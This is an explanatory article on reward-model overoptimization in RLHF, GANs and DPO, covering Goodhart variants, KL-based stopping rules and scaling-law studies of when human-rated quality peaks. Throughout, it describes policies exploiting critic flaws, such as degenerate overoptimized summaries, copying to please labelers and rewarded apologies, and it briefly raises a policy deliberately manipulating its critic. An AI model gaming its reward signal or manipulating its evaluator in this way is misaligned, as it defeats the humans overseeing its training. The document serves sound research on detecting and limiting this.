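# Human judgment as the stopping rule when a model is trained against a learned critic

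## The training loop and the points at which a person can stop it

Many qualities that people want from an AI system, such as how good a summary is or how lifelike a generated photograph looks, are hard to write as a formula. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a critic, to score outputs. Training then adjusts the first model, called the policy, step by step so that its outputs score higher. For language models, the critic is usually a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. For one family of image generators, it is a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real or generated.

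A critic is only an approximation, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find outputs that score well without being good. The decision to stop therefore has to be based on some other signal. Often that signal is the judgment of people who look at outputs and decide whether training has gone far enough, which saved version to keep, and whether to release it. A stopping rule consists of the signal and the threshold at which someone acts on it.

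Training a language model against a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one stage among several in current practice. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now also train directly on that check. They still use the learned critic for everything that no program can check.

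### Once round the loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an example of the whole cycle. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a model that condenses Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their starting policy was a language model that had already learned to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts.

Paid labelers then read posts and picked the better of two candidate summaries for each. The candidates came from the current policy, earlier models, or the human authors. Before reading a post, the labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The project collected 64,832 comparisons.

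The reward model learned from these choices. For a post x and a summary y it returns a number r(x, y), and training adjusts it to make this loss small, on average over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful. A gap of 0 predicts an even split among labelers, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 3 predicts that 95% will.

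Next the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. One run went through a million such episodes, and no one had to read the summaries during it. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during such a run. People can compare a checkpoint's outputs with those of a fixed opponent, and the share of comparisons it wins is its win rate. Against the human-written summaries, the policy with 1.3 billion parameters reached a win rate of 61%, while a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation reached 43%. The cycle can then repeat with fresh summaries for the labelers and a new reward model.

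Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model frozen while the policy trained. A frozen critic's scores are comparable throughout training, but the policy may start producing outputs unlike any the critic was trained on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had encountered this problem with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They usually asked people to compare short clips throughout training and kept refitting the critic. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely.

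Retraining the reward model during a run helps with some tasks and not with others. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, retrained theirs 19 times. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained against a frozen reward model. For simple style changes, the two policies did about equally well. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless went back to large batches of comparisons to control label quality more closely.

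A discriminator changes far more often. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving in response to the other. In their experiments the two models took turns, one update each. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample x the score

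D(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_gen(x) )

where p_data and p_gen are the probability densities of real and generated samples. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, the score is 1/2 everywhere. It follows that a generator can improve a great deal while its score hardly moves, because the discriminator has improved too. A frozen reward model has the opposite defect as a guide, since its score can go on climbing after the outputs have begun to get worse. In neither case is the critic's score enough to tell anyone when to stop.

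### Score, rating and truth

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The critic's score, C, is the number that training tries to raise. The human rating, H, is how people judge an output with the time and information they are given. The truth, T, is whether the output is actually correct or good, as established by a stronger check than the ordinary rating. That check might be a line-by-line comparison with the original post for a summary, or a thorough set of tests for a computer program.

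C departs from H because the reward model was trained on a limited number of human choices about a limited range of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits and checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it about 76% of the time. The same reward model also scored a post's title repeated twice above the title given once in about 40% of cases, and a policy can exploit either flaw.

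H also departs from T for more ordinary reasons, such as haste. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on an average query, and the researchers trained the reward model on the assumption that any given answer had a 10% chance of being random. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalize copying, and some labelers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from its source, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose choices trained it, since a good result may show only that the policy has fitted their habits.

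People may also care about more than one quality in a summary. In a hard case that Stiennon and colleagues picked out, a woman wrote that she felt anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The majority may have had a sound reason, since the inaccurate summary covered more of the post, but their choice is a poor guide to which summary was accurate.

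T is better defined for some questions than for others. Whether a summary contains a false statement has a definite answer, but there may be no definite answer to which of two decent summaries is better. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. For questions of taste, T is little more than a slower and better-informed version of H. The difference between T and H matters most when an output can look correct but be wrong.

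These gaps might be harmless if people used the critic only to measure quality, but training uses it as a target. According to an adage known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Machine learning researchers call the result overoptimization, where the critic's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it in their summarizer. Labelers' ratings of its summaries first rose and then fell as optimization continued.

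Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may score just as well on new prompts, because it has learned to raise the critic's score in ways that no longer serve the goal. Testing on new prompts with the same critic therefore won't reveal the problem, so a stopping rule needs a signal from a source other than that critic.

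### How far the policy has moved

Researchers often measure the amount of optimization by how much the policy's behavior has changed, and the usual measure is the KL distance (for Kullback–Leibler) from the starting policy. Take an output that the trained policy produces, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm. The average over many outputs is the KL distance, in units called nats:

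KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), with y drawn from π

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. The distance is zero if nothing has changed, and about 3 nats if the trained policy's outputs are typically 20 times more probable than they were under the starting policy. It is strictly a divergence, because swapping the two policies generally changes the result, but people still call it a distance.

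A simpler way to optimize involves no training at all. In best-of-n, someone draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one the critic scores highest. The KL distance then follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible outputs by score, so that a single draw lands at a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u with probability uⁿ, which gives it the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

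log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the real distance cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the real distance when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an output, as with most longer texts.

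Beirami and colleagues also showed that, when the critic itself is the judge, the win rate of best-of-n against a single draw is at most n/(n+1), or 89% for n = 8. The win rate can be much lower when people judge, and it can fall as n grows.

KL distance is a poor way to compare policies produced by different methods, though it works well enough within one method. The final summarizers of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from their starting policies. By the formula for best-of-n's KL distance, best-of-n would need more than three million draws per post to move 14 nats. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable gain.

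Training often includes a penalty that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) from the reward model's score for each summary y of a text x, where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and β is a number chosen in advance. A larger β holds the policy closer to π₀.

### Where a person can step in

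Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, before the critic's score has stopped rising. A person can do this during the run. Ziegler and colleagues sent labelers sets of four outputs at a steady rate, two from the starting policy and two from the current one, and the labelers' choices showed how often the current policy won. Someone watching could stop the run when this win rate flattened or fell, although these runs had a planned length of two million episodes. A penalty on KL distance can partly substitute for early stopping. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected quality much as early stopping would, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on other training settings.

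After a run, people can compare the saved checkpoints and keep one that is not the last. This is safer than halting a run, because a dip that turns out to be noise doesn't end training early. The choice still depends on what the comparison measures. Lambert reports that the team behind Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, passed over the checkpoints that scored highest on chat benchmarks, which another language model judges, and chose one that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The team thus relied less on a stand-in for H and more on tests closer to T.

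The last chance to stop comes before release, when a company can still decline to ship the finished model. By then it has paid for the training and probably announced a release date, but it can also gather evidence that training doesn't provide, for example by serving two versions to different users and comparing their reactions.

People hold these positions because they cannot take the critic's place, which would require them to judge every output. Christiano and colleagues described human feedback as "prohibitively expensive" as the direct reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned critic, they needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The comparisons for the Reddit summarizer took thousands of labeler hours, and judging every summary in a single run of a million episodes would, at the same pace, take about fifteen times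 as long. Studying overoptimization with real people is also costly, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model. Their setup therefore has a substitute for H but does not include T.

Choosing among a dozen checkpoints is a much smaller job than scoring a million episodes, so people may be able to make a few hundred careful comparisons for each checkpoint. It also puts far less optimization pressure on human judgment than the million episodes put on the critic, which is a reason to trust human judgment more. But the reward model learned from human choices, so by the time people compare the checkpoints, training has already pushed the policy towards whatever such people tend to like, including what they like by mistake. Stopping at the peak of H protects against errors that only the critic makes, but that may not be the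 peak of T.

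## How rated quality rises and falls as the critic is optimized

Stiennon and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2020. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that the policies ranged from lightly to very heavily optimized. Paid labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Labelers judged that light optimization against the critic improved the summaries. With more optimization, the win rate lagged behind the critic's predictions and then dropped. Under the heaviest optimization, the critic's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

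The most extreme policy had moved 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the team's final summarizers had moved 14 and 18. The human-written summary of one post says that a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane demand for a change of "policy." Stiennon and colleagues published eight such summaries, all of which contain three question marks in a row and the words "negatively effecting," whether the post is about a broken fridge, unemployment or old scars. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but any labeler would reject them within seconds. Labelers would find it much harder to tell a policy just past its peak from one just before it.

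The same team also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws per post, which is about 6.6 nats. They optimized ROUGE as well as reward models. ROUGE is an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Labelers' preference for the ROUGE-optimized summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. Overoptimization therefore also happens with metrics that aren't learned, and a better critic seems to delay it.

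Stiennon and colleagues could measure only a few points on such a curve, enough to show that a peak exists but not to predict where it will be for the next critic.

### A gold model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project on training models to follow instructions. The gold model scored pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the higher-scoring answer was always marked as preferred. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train critics of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one of these critics and used the gold model to check whether its answers had actually improved.

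*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same design and explains that the gold model is much larger than the critic to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any critic to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

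best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α controls the early rise and β controls the later fall. Their values depend on the critic and the optimization method. Researchers also use β for the strength of a KL penalty, which is a separate quantity.

The best-of-n formula is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose it from results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated best among several candidates. That formula can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the critic's own score, which kept climbing and, at large distances, rose roughly in proportion to d.

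The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the scores for single questions are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a critic of 12 million parameters picked the correct answer, "A sponge," from 10 draws, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 100 draws, the critic picked an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a wrong answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

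### Where the peak lies

The formulas give the position of the peak directly, since the slope of the curve is zero there. For best-of-n:

dR/dd = α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β)

The gain at the peak is α²/(4β), and all of it has gone by the time d reaches α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β·d*, and the curve returns to zero at e·d*, or about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

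Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for some critic and best-of-n. I made up these values to keep the arithmetic simple. The number of draws follows from the usual formula for best-of-n's KL distance.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Draws per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Six draws give three quarters of the possible gain. Going as far past the peak in d as six draws fall short of it takes 22,000 draws, and erasing the gain takes 24 million. With these values, the computation required would stop most people before overoptimization did much harm. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because a run continues until someone ends it.

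Under these formulas, the curve is flat near the peak, so with best-of-n, missing d* by 25% loses only about 6% of the peak gain. Larger errors do more harm past the peak than before it. Stopping at half of d* keeps 75% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning, while going to twice d* keeps none of it with best-of-n and 61% with reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold and the position of the peak is uncertain by a factor of two either way, it is better to err on the side of stopping early.

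Recent work with human ratings gives some theoretical backing for the square root. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered a fixed set of items and a gentle form of selection that gives each item a weight of exp(s·z). Here z is the critic's score in standard deviations from the average, and s is the strength of selection. When s is small, the average human rating rises by s·ρ·σ, where ρ is the correlation between the critic's scores and the human ratings and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The KL distance is about s²/2. Substituting one into the other gives

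gain ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · √KL

The early rise is therefore proportional to √KL, and its steepness depends on how well the critic agrees with people. The next term in the expansion is proportional to KL. If its coefficient is negative, the two terms together have the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula.

To test this, Choi and colleagues used summaries, machine translations and short stories that several people had rated. In most of the tests, one person's ratings replaced the critic and the average of the other raters' scores measured quality. They estimated the two coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the remaining 70%. Using both terms gave more accurate predictions than using the first alone. The test went only to a KL distance of 0.1 nats, about half that of choosing the better of two draws. This is far short of a peak, and Choi and colleagues warn that a negative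 second coefficient does not predict an eventual decline. The human evidence for the formula therefore covers only the initial rise in quality, and the evidence for what happens later comes from gold models.

### Critic size, data and policy size

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger critics did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with critic size to make the peak gold score predictable. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every critic size, and only β fell as the critic grew. The best d grows exponentially with α/β, so a modest fall in β moves the peak a long way. If the ratio rises from 2 to 3, the best d becomes 2.7 times as large, the KL distance at the peak 7.4 times as large, and the peak gain 1.8 times as large. A stopping point that suited a small critic could therefore be far too early for a large one.

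Training critics on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, critics of every size did hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same data brought no improvement over a single pass. Gao and colleagues noted that some of their unpublished results contradicted the finding that large critics have about the same threshold as small ones.

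*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar effect of the amount of data, using a different gold model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A critic trained on a smaller set of 20,000 comparisons was less accurate, and overoptimization began earlier under two of the three training methods. Under the third, the paper's proposed remedy, gold scores rose throughout.

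Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same critic. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, even though a stronger policy could plausibly find a critic's weaknesses sooner. The gap between the critic's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher level and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Neither policy could deliberately manipulate its critic, and Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

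### Training without a separate critic

A popular family of methods omits the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt x with a preferred and a rejected output, it adjusts the policy π to reduce

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x) ] − β log[ π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ] )

where π₀ is the starting policy and σ the logistic function. This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with β·log(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score. The policy thus acts as its own critic, and researchers call this quantity the implicit reward. The β here does the work of a KL penalty.

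In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in rated quality with methods that have no separate critic. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4, another language model, judged the resulting summaries against the human-written ones in the dataset.

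Win rates rose with KL distance and then fell. Loosely constrained policies often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only four checkpoints before the end of the pass, so the real peaks may have come earlier. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Unlike in Gao's result, policy size made a difference. One likely reason is that the policy and the critic are the same network here, so a larger policy is also a larger critic.

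A small example from Rafailov and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. This is possible because the comparisons constrain only the balance between A and B.

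Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relationship to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward separated preferred from rejected outputs, so these usual training statistics did not reliably indicate overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, because DPO tends to produce longer and longer answers, but overoptimization persisted and may have become worse.

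Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favor either formula. *RePO* (2025) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to another direct method, again with GPT-4 as the judge, but measured distance as the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected outputs. Because so many pairings of measure and formula fit, there is reason to trust the general shape but be careful with the exact equation. The studies also differ in their tasks, judges and measures, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of such failures, holds that they support shared mechanisms of failure but no universal law.

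### Retraining the critic between rounds

Retraining the critic during a run keeps it familiar with the current policy's outputs, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, that α and β are the same in every round, and that distances and gains simply add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

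R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round over the same distance, retraining adds βd log k. With four rounds, that is about 1.4βd.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = k·exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the old distance, and the gain there is also k times the old one. Under these assumptions each round adds as much as the first, so four rounds bring four times the gain. This can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues said that the result could hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

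In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and critics of 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, a new critic learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained against that critic for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

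Retraining narrowed the gap between the critic's score and the gold score from round to round. Beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, the gold score of the first-round policy collapsed to below zero, while policies from the fourth round stayed above zero at similar distances. But for most variants the gains flattened after three rounds instead of repeating steadily as in Gao's calculation, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The averages also didn't show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of critic and gold scores, the two diverged again at large KL distances in every round.

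Training each new critic on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the critics from all rounds was not clearly better than using the newest one, at least with the smaller critics. The most reliable way to begin a round was to restart from the original policy instead of the trained one.

Gao's calculation assumes that each round continues from where the previous one ended, the approach that did worst in the experiment. Policies that had overoptimized in an early round did not recover when they got a better critic, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is partly because a heavily optimized policy produces less varied outputs, which leaves further training with little to select from. Anyone who plans to retrain the critic should still stop each round before the policy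 overoptimizes, or at least keep the earlier checkpoints.

New human comparisons are expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proposed reusing the old ones. Their method periodically retrains the critic on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Each pair's weight is the probability of its two outputs under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. They proved that with enough data this produces the best critic available for the current policy's outputs, whereas the ordinary procedure may not, even with unlimited data. The guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, and the weights can grow very fast. An output whose log-probability has risen by 14 nats is more than a million times as likely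 as before, so a few pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues mention a way to limit this by flattening the weights, which introduces some bias.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a critic that adapts during training by reading the policy's internal activations. It gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If that model were kept fixed, it would keep rewarding apologies throughout training.

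Retraining the critic on new human comparisons can remove errors such as rewarding needless apologies, if the raters dislike those apologies. Retraining brings the critic closer to the human rating, so where the raters are wrong, the critic will learn their mistake more exactly.

### Why an accurate critic may still be a poor one to train against

Before training, a developer would like to know how far a model can be optimized against a critic before rated quality falls. The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the critic's preferred output matches the reference label. Most of the benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, use this or a similar measure. The survey also says that a good benchmark should correlate with the performance of the policies trained with the critics.

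A critic's pairwise accuracy is a rather poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and critics of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. One reason is that a critic's accuracy depends on which pairs it judges. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation, it agreed with labelers 71% of the time. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed 62% of the time. The labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 69% to about 60%, so these pairs were probably harder for everyone. Still, a critic has to judge pairs of this second kind late in training.

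Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied how to design a benchmark that predicts overoptimization. They recommend that the better and worse answers differ as little as possible except in correctness, so that a critic can't score well by relying on length or style. They also recommend testing each critic on many comparisons, with a wide range of answers from a variety of models. However, the benchmark designs that tracked overoptimization most closely were worse at predicting some other aspects of performance. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the goal.

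*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that accuracy can mislead. Its critics were language models that read two stories and chose the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. The critics had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's choices. Each policy then wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, and DPO updated it according to the critic's choices.

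At every size, critics that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than critics that answered at once. In seven of eight matched settings, however, the policy trained with the critic that answered at once reached a higher peak rating. When critic and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning critic peaked at 803 on the gold model's Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the other critic peaked at 961. If the usual Elo scale applies, the gold model would prefer the 803 version to the 501 version about 85% of the time.

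The ranking of the critics also depended on when training ended. A reasoning critic with no special training in judging stories produced a lower peak than the trained one, but at step 460 its policy scored 542, against 501 for the trained critic's policy. Anyone able to stop at the peak would have chosen the wrong critic by comparing policies at the final step. Partly trained versions of the reasoning critic sometimes produced better policies than the fully trained, more accurate version, so the critic's training seems to need a stopping rule too.

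The comparison between the two kinds of critic calls for caution because they differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also had no human ratings of the policies' stories, only scores from a gold model trained on votes on human-written stories. But the fall from 803 to 501 happened within a single run under a single judge, and the critic's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict it. For now, the way to find out how much optimization a critic can withstand is to train a policy against it and test the checkpoints.

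## Why the peak exists and what stopping early can guarantee

Every critic makes errors, and training against it selects partly for those errors. This explains why the critic's score overstates the gain in quality, but not why quality would fall. If quality only leveled off, a long run would waste computation but do no harm, so nobody would need to stop early.

### Why ordinary noise gives no peak

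In the simplest model, the critic's score is the sum of quality and noise:

C = Q + Z

Q is the quality that the critic is supposed to measure. In ordinary training that is the human rating, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it is the gold score. Z is an error independent of Q. If both have normal distributions, the expected quality of an output with score c is

E[Q | C = c] = E[Q] + (c − E[Q] − E[Z]) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

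The fraction is the covariance of Q and C divided by the variance of C. Because Z is independent of Q, the covariance is Var(Q) and the variance of C is Var(Q) + Var(Z).

When quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. An output that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. In both cases expected quality keeps rising with the score, so there is no peak. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for small, bounded noise of any shape. Since their gold scores did fall, they concluded that either the noise was of some other kind or another mechanism caused the fall.

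Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this loss regressional Goodhart, the first of their four kinds, and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this kind as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Someone who knows the two variances can discount every score by the right fraction. The discount corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so it gives no reason to stop.

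Gao and colleagues connect this effect to their fitted curves, in which the gold score, from the start, rises less steeply than the critic's score. They interpret the difference in slope as the regressional part of the loss, and they calculate that retraining the critic between rounds doesn't recover that part.

### Three other ways for a measure to fail

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The critic may have learned a simplified relationship that was accurate enough for its training examples, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

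Gao and colleagues illustrate the first route with answer length. Suppose quality is 10L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words, and all the training examples have fewer than 200 words. A critic that scores answers at 8L is off by at most 1 point on these examples. Quality peaks at 500 words, where it is 25 and the critic's score is 40. At 1,000 words, the critic's score has risen to 80 but quality has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

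Quality can fall far in this example only if the critic is badly wrong about some outputs. If its score were within ε of the quality of every possible output, the output with the highest score could be at most 2ε worse than the best one. But testing the critic on ordinary outputs can't establish that bound for the unusual outputs that training may reach. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

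Causal Goodhart occurs when a correlation is mistaken for a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, so a critic may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add words without adding information. The answers need not be longer than the longest in the training data, unlike in the extremal example. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who coaches students in test-taking. Scores on two tests that used to rise and fall together then become less closely related, because one of the factors they share no longer varies as it did. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects in their experiments to look much like regressional ones.

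Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras for the reward, which left more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant doubt the history but accept the mechanism. The equivalent in training is a policy that deliberately manipulates its critic, which the policies in Gao's experiments could not do.

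Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to cause most of the fall in gold scores. On this reading, larger critics overoptimize less because they remain accurate on stranger outputs. This is plausible, but the experiments measured the total fall, not how much each mechanism contributed.

### Rare but enormous errors

Noise can produce a peak without any of these mechanisms if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does in a power law but not in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studied the same sum of quality and noise and found only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the noise was normal. When the noise followed a power law and had a thicker tail than quality, the score and quality were negatively correlated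 among the top scores. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the critic's scores for the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score within any limit on KL distance from the starting policy, however small. Moving a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores produces such a policy.

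For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Scores above 100 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 1.5 points at a KL distance of 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above 10,000 once in 10,000 outputs raises the average by about the same amount at a KL distance of only 0.0017 nats. If these scores come from errors, average quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

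A cap on KL distance therefore can't guarantee good results when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think a policy trained under such a cap would probably end up with about the quality it started with. It could keep raising its average score by making its rare errors more extreme, and giving up some quality would lower its score less than making those errors less frequent. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think catastrophic Goodhart is possible but not the most likely result. A critic with bounded scores prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping scores can create new errors where the real stakes are unbounded, as in stock trading.

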